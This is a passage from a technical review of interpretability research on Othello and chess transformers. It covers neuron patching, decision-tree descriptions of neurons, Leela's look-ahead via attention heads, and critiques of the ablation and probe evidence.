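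As before, layer numbers start at zero and a square's letter gives its row. Column numbers also start at zero, so C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal that runs down and to the right from the left edge.

### From a layer to a neuron

Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0. C0 was a legal next move after H0 but not after G0, so he used the logit of C0 to measure the effect of patching. Patching the MLP blocks of layers 0, 5 and 6 had large effects. Testing all 16,384 neurons one at a time would have been slow, so he tested only those whose activations differed most between the two games.

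Noising these neurons one at a time showed that none was necessary. In denoising, however, several neurons restored part of C0's logit, and neuron 1393 of layer 5 (L5N1393) closed 75% of the gap by itself. We would expect these results from an OR circuit, and they also fit the model's training with dropout.

The 75% probably overstates what the neuron normally contributes. Its total effect was much larger than its direct contribution to C0's logit. In each of the two original runs, a neuron in layer 7, the last layer, strongly lowered C0's logit. Both neurons became much less active after the patch, which accounts for part of the recovery.

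To find what L5N1393 responds to, Nanda compared its input weights with the directions of a linear probe for the board. The neuron responds mainly to C0 being empty, D1 being "theirs" and E2 being "mine", which together make C0 a legal move that captures the disc on D1. The probe directions accounted for 64% of the neuron's input weights, so it also responds to something else in the residual stream.

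In the 30 positions where the neuron was most active across 50 games, D1 was always "theirs" and E2 was always "mine". Nearly all its high activations came from positions with the full diagonal pattern, but its activation was negative in many other positions with the same pattern. The pattern therefore seems necessary for a strong response but not sufficient. The neuron also raises the logit of D1 slightly, which is odd because D1 is occupied whenever the pattern is present.

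### A search over 1,036 patterns

The bag-of-heuristics researchers defined a board pattern as a line of squares whose contents make a move legal, and they counted 1,036 of them. We can check this count. If d squares lie beyond a square in some direction, there can be from 1 to d − 1 enemy discs, so that direction has d − 1 patterns. A corner has three directions with seven squares in each, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 patterns.

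The patterns for all 64 squares add up to 1,036, but this includes 19 for each of the four central squares, which are never empty. Only 960 patterns can occur in a game, with 15 to 18 for each playable square.

The researchers then scored how well every neuron detected patterns across 60,000 positions. Because a neuron can respond to several patterns, they scored it against a group of patterns and counted a firing as correct if any pattern in the group was present. They kept only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. Without this condition, a neuron that is active in every position would look like a perfect detector of all the patterns together.

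In total, 610 neurons had an F1-score above 0.99, mostly in the second half of the network. Neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 alone covered 75.2% of the patterns at that cutoff and 90.6% at a cutoff of 0.9. If those shares are out of 1,036 patterns, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the patterns that can actually occur.

A neuron that covers a pattern may also fire for other patterns. Suppose a neuron fires for three patterns that make G1 legal, each present in 1,000 positions and never together. Its F1-score against the group is 1. Against any one of the three patterns, its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/3, so its F1-score is 0.5. The result shows that the neurons detect when a move is legal along certain lines, but their firing does not always identify which line.

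To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers ablated each one on games that contained its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the target square by 1.5% on average and raised that of the other squares by 0.03% each. These figures seem to be percentage points, because 59 other squares gaining about 0.03 points each would roughly balance a loss of 1.5.

For the same reason, the 0.03% is poor evidence that the neurons affect only their own squares. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other moves together gain whatever probability the target loses. The logits of the other moves would be a better test, because they don't have to rise when the target's logit falls.

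The effect of a single neuron is also small. In the games that Nanda examined, legal moves had log probabilities of about −2, or a probability of about 13.5%. A drop of 1.5 percentage points reduces that probability by about a ninth. Redundancy among the neurons could explain why the effect is so small.

### Why the last layer pushes the other way

Ablating the pattern neurons in layer 7 instead raised the probability of the target square by 15% on average. Nearly all of these neurons strongly lower the logit of the move they recognise, which the researchers attribute to training on random legal moves.

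A move can be legal along several lines at once, so pattern neurons in the middle layers could upset the even spread of probability that this training rewards. Suppose each line adds 5 to a move's logit. A move that is legal along one line gets 5, and a move that is legal along three gets 15, so the softmax would make the second move about 22,000 times as likely as the first. A last-layer neuron that subtracts 10 from the second move's logit would make the two moves equally likely. Removing that neuron would make the second move far too probable, which is the direction of the measured effect.

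This remains a hypothesis. It predicts that the last layer should push hardest against moves that are legal along many lines, but the ablations did not separate moves by the number of lines. Nanda's patching results suggest another explanation, that the last layer compensates when an earlier component fails by opposing the move less. He suspected that dropout was the cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a layer that evens out the logits would also subtract less from a move that had received less support.

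Either way, the last layer can hide part of the effect of ablating earlier neurons, so the −1.5% average may understate how strongly those neurons promote legal moves.

### Neurons that follow the move number

The clock neurons mentioned earlier, such as neuron 18 in layer 0, fire in particular phases of the game and do not recognise any pattern. Some evidence suggests that they get their information from the positional encoding, the part of the input that gives each move's place in the list.

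The researchers suggest that clock neurons raise or lower the logits of moves depending on how far the game has progressed, which would help with edge and corner squares. They did not test this by ablating the neurons, so the evidence shows what the neurons respond to but not how they affect the model's output.

### Describing a neuron with a decision tree

The search over 1,036 patterns only finds neurons that match a pattern on the list. Singh and colleagues instead derive descriptions from the data by fitting a decision tree to every neuron. A decision tree predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no tests, each chosen according to the previous results. For L5N1393, an ideal tree would test whether D1 is "theirs", then whether E2 is "mine", then whether C0 is empty, and predict a high activation only if all three are true.

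The questions came from 320 facts about each position:

- Whether each of the 64 squares is "mine", "yours" or empty (192 facts).
- Which square the last move was played on (64 facts).
- Which squares the last move flipped (64 facts).

The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row. They also required at least 50 positions at each leaf (endpoint), so that a tree could not make a special rule for a handful of positions. Using up to 30,000 games improved the results only slightly.

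One kind of tree predicted the activation itself. Its score was

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − m)²

where a is the neuron's activation, â is the tree's prediction and m is the mean activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. Another kind of tree predicted only whether a neuron was on, meaning above 10% of its maximum activation, and the researchers scored it with F1.

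The trees did better than two simpler methods, a linear regression with an L1 penalty and RIPPER, a program that learns lists of if-then rules. The linear regression did worse because it adds up separate contributions and cannot express "only if all three are true". Suppose a neuron fires when three conditions hold, and each condition is true half the time, independently of the others. A tree with three questions has an R² of 1, while the best linear prediction has an R² of 3/7, or 0.43, because it also predicts some activity when only two conditions hold.

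In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had trees with an R² above 0.7. Singh and colleagues round this to "roughly half". But an R² of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard. If a neuron fires on 10% of positions, always with the same strength, a tree can miss a quarter of those firings completely and still score 0.73.

A tree limited to four questions also can't check every square of a pattern that covers five or more, and 428 of the 960 patterns that can occur are that long. A capture of three discs, for example, involves five squares, because it includes the empty square at one end and the player's own disc at the other. The inputs also leave out the move number, so a tree would have to estimate the time from which squares are occupied, and clock neurons should score badly. A low score therefore doesn't show that a neuron follows no rule.

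The researchers checked the trees against the model's weights. For each neuron, they listed the board facts whose probe directions matched its input weights unusually well, then measured how many of these facts the tree also picked out. The trees again did better than the simpler methods. The check is useful because the weights don't depend on which positions the trees saw in training.

### From trees to rules

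Each route from the top of a tree to a leaf is a chain of answers, so it can be read as an AND of conditions. The researchers turned a whole tree into a rule in three steps:

1. Sort the leaves into "on" and "off". For trees that predict an activation, use the cutoff that makes the values within each group as similar as possible.
2. Write the route to each "on" leaf as an AND, and join the routes with ORs.
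3. Simplify the result. For example, "not theirs and not empty" becomes "mine".

A program can search the rules with a query such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", and it returns every neuron whose rule is true under those conditions. Researchers can therefore start from a piece of game logic and look for the neurons that might implement it.

A rule describes when a neuron fires but not what the neuron writes. When Singh and colleagues looked for neurons that fire when G2 flips, the two best matches marked G2 as "theirs", but the next two did something else related to G2. Tests on the model itself are therefore needed to find out whether the rules explain its behaviour, and the researchers ran two.

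### Replacing neurons with their trees

In the first test, the researchers replaced the output of every neuron whose R² was above 0.7 with its tree's prediction, in several layers at once, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They excluded layer 7, which simple rules explain poorly. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its outputs stayed close to the originals as measured by KL divergence. When they removed the same neurons or held them at their average values, performance dropped sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6.

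Without the comparison to removal, the good result might only have meant that these neurons don't matter. But the test is easier to pass than it looks. The neurons with poor trees, including 1,135 in layer 5, kept their real activations. The trees also received the true board from a program, whereas a real neuron has only what the earlier layers have computed. In the early layers, a tree may therefore supply information about the board that the model hasn't computed yet.

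Trees that read the board from the model's probe directions fitted the neurons about as well as trees given the true board, but the replacement experiments used the true board. Repeating those experiments with the probe-based trees would show how much access to the true board helped.

### Ablating the neurons for one pattern

In the second test, the researchers checked whether a neuron's rule predicts where the neuron matters. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that each make a move there legal. One ran along a diagonal and the other along a row or column, and both were equally far from the centre of the board. They picked one at random as the target and used the other as the control.

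They then zeroed the activations of the neurons whose rules matched the target pattern, using positions from 500 test games. Some positions contained the target pattern but not the control, and the others contained the control but not the target. If the rules are right, the move's probability should fall much more in the first group. Zero is a more reasonable replacement here than in many other experiments because it is close to the value of a pattern neuron that isn't firing.

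The usual accuracy measure barely changes with this kind of damage, because a prediction counts as an error only if an illegal move enters the top K, where K is the number of legal moves. In one example, ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, but the illegal moves had logits of about 2.19, so the prediction still counted as correct. A drop of that size cuts the probability of a move that started at one in eight by almost 99%.

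The researchers therefore also counted how often the move's probability fell below 1%, 5% or 10% of its original value.

| Measure | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Ratio | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 1.85 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Drop in probability (points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
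| Below 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 3.9 | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |
| Below 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 3.1 | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Below 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 3.1 | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |

The abstract reports a "5-10 fold" stronger effect than in the control. Only two of the ten ratios in the table fall in that range, and both come from the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares next to the centre after finding poor results there, and suggest that those squares share more of their neurons. This may be true, but choosing the squares after seeing the results makes the larger ratios less convincing. The control rate used to calculate the ratio of 10 is also only 0.76%, so a small change in that rate would change the ratio a lot.

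Over all 60 squares, the drop in probability was less than twice as large as with the control pattern. The two patterns lead to the same move and lie equally far from the centre, so this is still evidence that the rules identify neurons with some preference for the right pattern, though the preference is modest.

We would expect a large control effect if the neurons resemble those in the earlier search, many of which respond to several patterns for the same move. A neuron that fires for both the diagonal and the row will support the move in both groups of positions, and its tree can describe this correctly with an OR. The control effect may therefore reflect how the model groups its patterns more than errors in the trees. Leaving out neurons whose rules also match the control pattern would separate the two explanations.

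### What the ablations leave unexplained

Even in positions with the target pattern, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of cases, and it stayed above 10% of that value in 71%. For a move with an initial probability of one in eight, the logit must drop by about 4.7 to reach the 1% threshold, but the average drop was 1.61. So in most cases the model could still identify the move as legal without the neurons that were supposed to detect why it was legal. Singh and colleagues conclude that their account leaves out other mechanisms.

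The design of the test could explain some of the shortfall. The positions in the target group exclude the control pattern, but they can contain other patterns that make the same move legal, such as a capture along a different diagonal. In those positions, ablating the target pattern's neurons should not remove the move. Restricting the test to positions where only the target pattern makes the move legal would give a clearer answer.

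The rest probably comes from the model itself. Neurons whose decision trees fit poorly may detect the same pattern, and the last layer may lower a move's logit less once the move has lost support from other neurons. The model may also use a neighbouring disc as a rough cue, since a legal square must have one, and ablating pattern neurons would not remove that cue. When the bag-of-heuristics researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, they saw the logits of legal moves rise gradually and those of illegal moves fall. Illegal squares next to a disc tended to keep higher logits than other illegal squares.

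### Trees fitted to sparse features

Superposition is another possible reason why the trees fall short. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) argues that individual neurons mix several features, which limits how well any tree can describe them. To avoid this, Zhang trained a smaller, six-layer model on a six-by-six board and replaced its MLP blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP block using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. The trees then described these units, called features, instead of neurons. They could test up to ten facts, chosen from about 700.

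| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% |

In the first layer, most features follow very simple rules, such as "nobody has played on square 19 yet". The later layers, where we would expect the model to work out legal moves, have few features that a tree describes almost perfectly. If superposition were the main obstacle in Othello-GPT, separating the features should have helped most in those layers. The comparison is loose, because the two models differ in size and one study used R² and the other F1. Zhang's scores may also be somewhat too high, because the trees learned from samples with equal numbers of active and inactive positions, which makes rare features score better.

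Zhang also fitted random forests, which are more powerful classifiers that combine the votes of 100 trees, but for 13% of the transcoder features neither method reached an F1-score of 0.9. This suggests that the 700 facts don't include whatever these features respond to. One of the extra facts that helped was the state of the game. A feature in layer 1 follows the rule "at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves", and its activation grew from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32. It resembles the clock neurons of Othello-GPT, but it depends on the board as well as the time.

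Zhang also intervened on the features. In one position, nine features in layer 4 had rules about an enemy disc on a particular square. Setting them to zero raised the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.37%, while changing an unrelated feature left it at 0.02%. The probability of the moves that depended on the disc fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%, so the intervention did not simply erase the disc from the model's representation of the board. Zeroing the corresponding features in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. All six of Zhang's interventions used positions from the same game, so they show that such features can influence the choice of moves but not how often they do.

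## Chess transformers: squares, heads and look-ahead

The value of a chess move depends on what both players do next, so researchers have mostly studied where chess transformers store information about later moves. The experiments below patch or ablate whole squares, attention heads, single attention weights, directions in the residual stream and learned features, but none patches individual MLP neurons.

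### Choosing positions that need look-ahead

Leela computes a move's logit from the final vectors at only two squares, the source square the piece leaves and the target square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, the information on the target square of a move two turns ahead should affect the move Leela plays now.

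Each player's turn counts as one move, so the player to move makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In the paper's main example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, to discard the easy ones. A puzzle stayed in the dataset if it met three conditions:

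- The weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's expected reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles passed the filter, which favours sacrifices. In 83% of these puzzles, the first and second moves have the same target square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just landed there. The share was 47% in the original puzzles.

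Each puzzle also needed a corrupted version, which a program found in four steps:

1. Make every possible small change of certain kinds: add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move one other piece to an empty square. This gives a few hundred legal candidates in a typical position.
2. Keep the candidates that lower Leela's probability for the correct move to less than 10%.
3. Discard those that lower the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, and those that make the position clearly better for the player according to Leela.
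4. From the rest, choose the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

The two positions then differ in a detail that strongly affects Leela's output but has little effect on the weak network's. Patching between them should locate computations that the weak network lacks. These may include look-ahead, but selecting positions this way doesn't guarantee it.

### Patching one square

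In their first experiment, Jenner and colleagues noised the residual stream at one square after one layer and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), fell.

In the early layers, the square with the altered piece had the largest effect, because nothing else in the input differed. In the last layers, the first move's target square mattered most, because Leela reads the move's logit from it. In the layers between, the third move's target square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%.

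The control is the largest effect among the 61 or so remaining squares in each puzzle, averaged over puzzles. At layer 10 it was 0.55. It is a demanding control because it compares a square chosen in advance with the best of many others.

The second move's target square had no comparable effect when it differed from the first move's. One possible reason is that most replies in the dataset are obvious. Another is that a network that no longer represents the opponent's best defence will still rate the first move highly, so noising that information has little effect. In that case, the experiment would miss information that Leela uses.

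### One attention weight out of 1.5 million

For the third move to influence the first, information has to move between their squares, and only attention can move it. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

An attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

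This evidence is unusually precise because the intervention changes only one of about 1.5 million attention weights. But in most puzzles, zeroing the weight had an effect smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 is only one of the routes the information can take.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move. By inspecting attention patterns, the researchers found 22 heads that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack.

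To test this, they zeroed the weights that carry information out of the third move's target square, but only in heads for the piece that makes that move. They kept the weight between the move's source and target squares so that the network could still consider the move itself. They used only puzzles whose solution continues past the third move.

The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or for a random square, had little effect. The intervention covered a group of weights spread over more than 20 heads, so the result does not show that any one of those heads is necessary.

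### Reading the third move with a probe

The third line of evidence is a probe modelled on L12H12. It takes the first move's target square t₁ as given, and scores each square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here h_y is the residual stream at square y, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce its 768 numbers to 32. A softmax over the 64 squares turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form then predicts the third move's source square.

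After layer 12, the first probe found the correct target square in 92% of held-out puzzles, compared with 15% for probes on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. This high accuracy depends on the filter, which keeps only puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line of play. We shouldn't expect 92% in ordinary positions, where several third moves may be reasonable.

All the effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first and second moves have different target squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 did less damage than zeroing the other 4,095, the reverse of the main result. So the evidence is strongest for sacrifices, and L12H12 may do something else in other positions.

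Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela represents future moves on the best line and uses them to choose its first move. They do not claim to have found the algorithm or shown that Leela compares different lines.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studies longer lines in the same network. It groups puzzles by the pattern of their target squares, using a new digit for each new square. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent replies on the square where the player just moved, and the player then moves to a different square. In a 123 puzzle, all three target squares differ.

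The patched unit was again the residual stream at one square. Patching the target square of the fifth move (the player's third turn) usually lowered the log odds of the correct first move, but the size of the drop depended on the last three moves of the line.

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's target square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent replies on the player's square, then the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
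| All three target squares differ | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player moves to the square where the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The same ordering held for third moves, and Cruz suggests that it extends to seventh moves, so the network may reuse one mechanism at different distances. The evidence for the seventh move is weaker because he had only 2,200 puzzles that long, and his probes predicted the move's target square with low accuracy, though better than on a random network.

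Which heads mattered also varied with the type of puzzle. L12H12 had its largest average effect, a fall of 0.73 in log odds, in a group of 112 puzzles. In 123 puzzles, no head had a strong effect. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and L12H17, in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines that did not. Ranking heads by their average effect over all puzzles would hide these differences, just as averaging over sentence patterns would hide differences in which components matter.

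Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had little effect. Either Leela doesn't use this information, or it uses it in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

To look for alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 positions in which Leela gave the first moves of two lines, A and B, a probability of about one half each. Patching the target square of line B's third move often raised the log odds of line A's first move, and vice versa. He concludes that the network considers several lines at once.

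The patch shows that B's third move supports B's first move while Leela is also representing line A, but it doesn't establish that Leela compares the two lines. The softmax makes the two first moves compete, so anything that lowers B's logit raises A's probability. If both moves start at 50% and B's logit falls by 1, A rises to 73% even if no part of the network compares them. Cruz found that L12H12 moved information within each line and not between them, which is consistent with Leela computing the two lines separately until the output.

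Cruz also says that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a network could have learned that a certain sacrifice tends to allow a rook check on the h-file, and could store that pattern on the rook's target square. It would then represent and use a future move without working through the position that follows each move.

### Correct moves that the last layers discard

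Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles that it almost solves. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped after a given layer. In Leela, they zeroed the output of every later attention and MLP block and kept the later normalisation steps.

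The moves obtained this way were sensible enough for complete games. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,082 after layer 10, then more steeply to 2,268 for the whole network.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if Leela ranked the correct move first after an intermediate layer but a different move first at the end. Using filters almost identical to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. In every forgotten puzzle, Leela found the rest of the solution after the correct first move was played.

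They repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, with much the same results:

- **One square:** Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers.
- **One attention weight:** Zeroing the same weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. It did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 weights in 61.6% of puzzles.
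- **Probe:** The probe for the third move was up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

Look-ahead therefore seems to work in these positions, but later computation overrides its result. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention block, so the last MLP block must have displaced it. That block's 1,024 neurons per square are natural candidates for a gradient screen followed by exact patching. Sandmann and colleagues did not identify the neurons responsible.

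### Are safe habits to blame?

Most forgotten puzzles (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They measured this with the hand-written evaluation terms of an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of the king. For a term c, the preference of a layer is the average change in c over the moves that the layer would play:

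preference = Σ π(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

where π(m) is the probability of move m. The late layers put more weight than earlier ones on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

For each term, the causal test pushed the activations in the residual stream along or against the direction that most increases the preference, averaged over ordinary positions. The strength of the push was chosen on half of a set of 10,000 general puzzles and tested on the other half.

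The best result came from reducing the network's sensitivity to the opponent's threats at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, which raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions under the same procedure did much worse, so the gain doesn't come from disturbing the network in general. The same intervention recovered 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the 71.7% probably overstates its role. The same push solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier answer to restore. It may just make Leela sacrifice and give check more often, which is usually correct in a puzzle. The push is also large, at half the typical length of the activation vector, and it fixed 519 puzzles but broke 129 that Leela had solved. Full games between the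 steered and normal networks would show whether the preference for safety is a mistake in general or only in puzzles.

The training objective does not seem to require the errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. They suggest that caution works in the positions Leela trained on and carries over to rare positions where it fails.

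These results limit the original finding without contradicting it. Leela represents and uses future moves in both solved and forgotten puzzles, but later computations can outweigh them, so finding a look-ahead mechanism is not enough to predict the move Leela plays. Both follow-up studies use the same network as Jenner and colleagues and build on their methods, so they are weak evidence about other chess networks. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran their causal tests on only one.

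### A pin, a placebo and the choice of measure

A 2026 study, *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, tested a 270-million-parameter transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search. The model predicts a move's value as one of a set of ranges, or buckets, and recommends the move with the highest predicted value.

The study concerns absolute pins, in which a piece can't leave its line without exposing its own king to attack. A linear probe detected pins well, beating a probe on the raw piece positions, a probe on an untrained network and a probe trained on random labels.

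The researchers then patched the activations along the pin direction, using the difference between average activations with and without a pin. The patch changed which value bucket the network chose. By the usual standards, this would add a causal result to the probe's correlational one.

Two controls weakened this result. The first used a placebo direction for a broader property, whether a king and a sliding piece (a rook, bishop or queen) are on the same line. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, yet a patch of the same size along it had a larger effect, so the network's values are sensitive to a related direction that isn't specific to pins. A comparison with random directions would have missed this, because most random directions have nothing to do with chess.

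In the second control, the recommended move rarely changed, although the value bucket often did. For example, suppose the buckets are 0.05 wide and a patch lowers the value of every move by 0.06. Every move then falls into a lower bucket, but the highest-valued move stays the same.

| Move | Value before | Value after | Bucket changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.56 | Yes |
| B | 0.53 | 0.47 | Yes |
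| C | 0.42 | 0.36 | Yes |

Every prediction lands in a new bucket, but A is still the best move. The bucket measure is evidence that the patch changes how the network evaluates the position, but not that the network uses the direction to decide what to play.

A better measure for the second claim is the difference in value between two moves, one that the pin should affect and one that it shouldn't. A shift that changes both values equally cancels out, as it does in a logit difference. Researchers who make claims about what the network plays should also report how often the recommended move changes.

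Jenner and colleagues used the log odds of the correct move against all the others, which uniform shifts don't affect. But the fall of 1.88 in log odds that would usually make Leela abandon a move with a probability of 50% only takes a move from 99% to 94%, so Leela would still choose it. Sandmann and colleagues instead counted changes of move. They took forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. After they zeroed the single weight in L12H12, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles.

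In both the 270-million-parameter network and a 9-million-parameter version, the probe for pins was most accurate at one layer, but the patch had its largest effect at another. As in Othello-GPT, probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer to patch.

### Tracing one move through learned features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains BT4 further, reports that it has 191 million parameters and that the look-ahead results come from the smaller, older network. Head numbers from the older network, such as L12H12, do not carry over to BT4.

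Lin and colleagues replaced the network's MLP blocks with transcoders, and its attention layers with a similar device that has many simple heads, only a few of which are active at each square. They changed the features that these replacements learned. To remove a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream.

Three chess players first rated how consistent the positions that activated each unit were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and MLP neurons only 2.05, which may partly explain why chess research has neglected neurons. BT4 has 1,536 neurons per layer for a stream of 1,024 numbers, fewer than usual for that width, which could force each neuron to respond to more things. But the ratings come from only three people, one with a chess rating of about 1000, and they measure how easy a neuron is to describe, not whether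 it affects the output.

In the main case study, White can give checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, where a bishop on d3 protects it. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 with 35.8%. The table shows how various interventions changed this.

| Intervention | What it changes | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.8% |
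| Block attention from d3 to h7 | Three attention features | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the output of those features | Three attention features | 0.7% |
| Copy "an enemy rook covers this square" from g7 to h7 | One attention feature | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 | The input | 91.7% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | One transcoder feature | 90.6% |

The copied rook feature is the most convincing result. It makes the network treat h7 as defended, and the probability of the mating move falls, as it should under the rules of chess. The evidence about the bishop is weaker. Blocking the features' input from the bishop lowered that probability by only about 5 percentage points. The drop to 0.7% required double strength, which leaves the opposite of the features in the stream instead of just removing them. Lin and colleagues say the first effect was small because similar features in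 other layers make up for the loss.

They explain the mistake by saying that the network overvalues defence, which goes further than their evidence. Removing the g2 pawn, or the feature that detects it, makes BT4 find the mate, so the pawn clearly matters. But when they tested the steps of their explanation, the changes were small. Weakening a feature for queen exchanges raised the probability of the mating move by 3.6 points, and making g7 look vulnerable lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. The pawn feature had an effect of about 62 points, so most of its influence remains unexplained.

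The mistake resembles a forgotten puzzle, since the network ranks a cautious move above a forced win. However, the two studies use different networks, and the mistake comes from a single position.

Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves across many positions, measuring overlap in the same way as Méloux and colleagues did for circuits. The average overlap was 7.05%, compared with 0.17% for random features. It fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Different moves therefore depend on largely different features, which fits Cruz's finding that information stays within each line. Some of this separation follows from the architecture, because Leela reads the logits of different moves from different squares.

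### Knight forks in a small human-like network

Maia-3 is a family of chess transformers that imitate human players at a chosen skill level. In a series of online posts, a researcher studied how its smallest version, with 5 million parameters and eight layers, finds knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. The researcher ablated individual attention heads by removing their output from the residual stream.

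Over 100 forks of a king and queen, removing head 5 of layer 5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in that layer changed it by no more than 0.14. The final post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3*, tested other kinds of move and cast doubt on the earlier impression that the head was a fork detector.

| Move | Average change in its logit without the head |
|---|---|
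| Knight fork of king and queen | −2.78 |
| Pawn fork of king and queen | +0.10 |
| Knight attack on a queen that creates no real threat | +0.56 |
| The same, on a rook | +0.13 |
| The same, on a bishop | −0.01 |
| The same, on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Good knight move that creates a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good quiet knight move | −0.30 |
| Bad knight move that creates a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight move | +0.78 |

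The head has almost no effect on pawn forks, which rules out the original claim that it detects forks in general. The researcher withdrew that claim and now describes the head as a "knight move auditor", which supports knight moves that create real threats and suppresses pointless ones.

The evidence for the second description is weaker than the evidence against the first. The post defines a good move as Maia's first choice, and a bad one as a move that Maia ranks low and gives a probability of at most 2%. If the head raised and lowered the logits of knight moves at random, Maia's first choices would still tend to be moves it raised, and the rejected moves would tend to be ones it lowered. Removing the head would then produce the same pattern of signs as the last four rows. Labelling the moves with an independent engine such as Stockfish would avoid this selection effect. The gap between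 quiet and threatening moves, and the rows about harmless attacks, are harder to explain this way. The researcher also tested only one skill setting and revised the definitions of the move types along the way.

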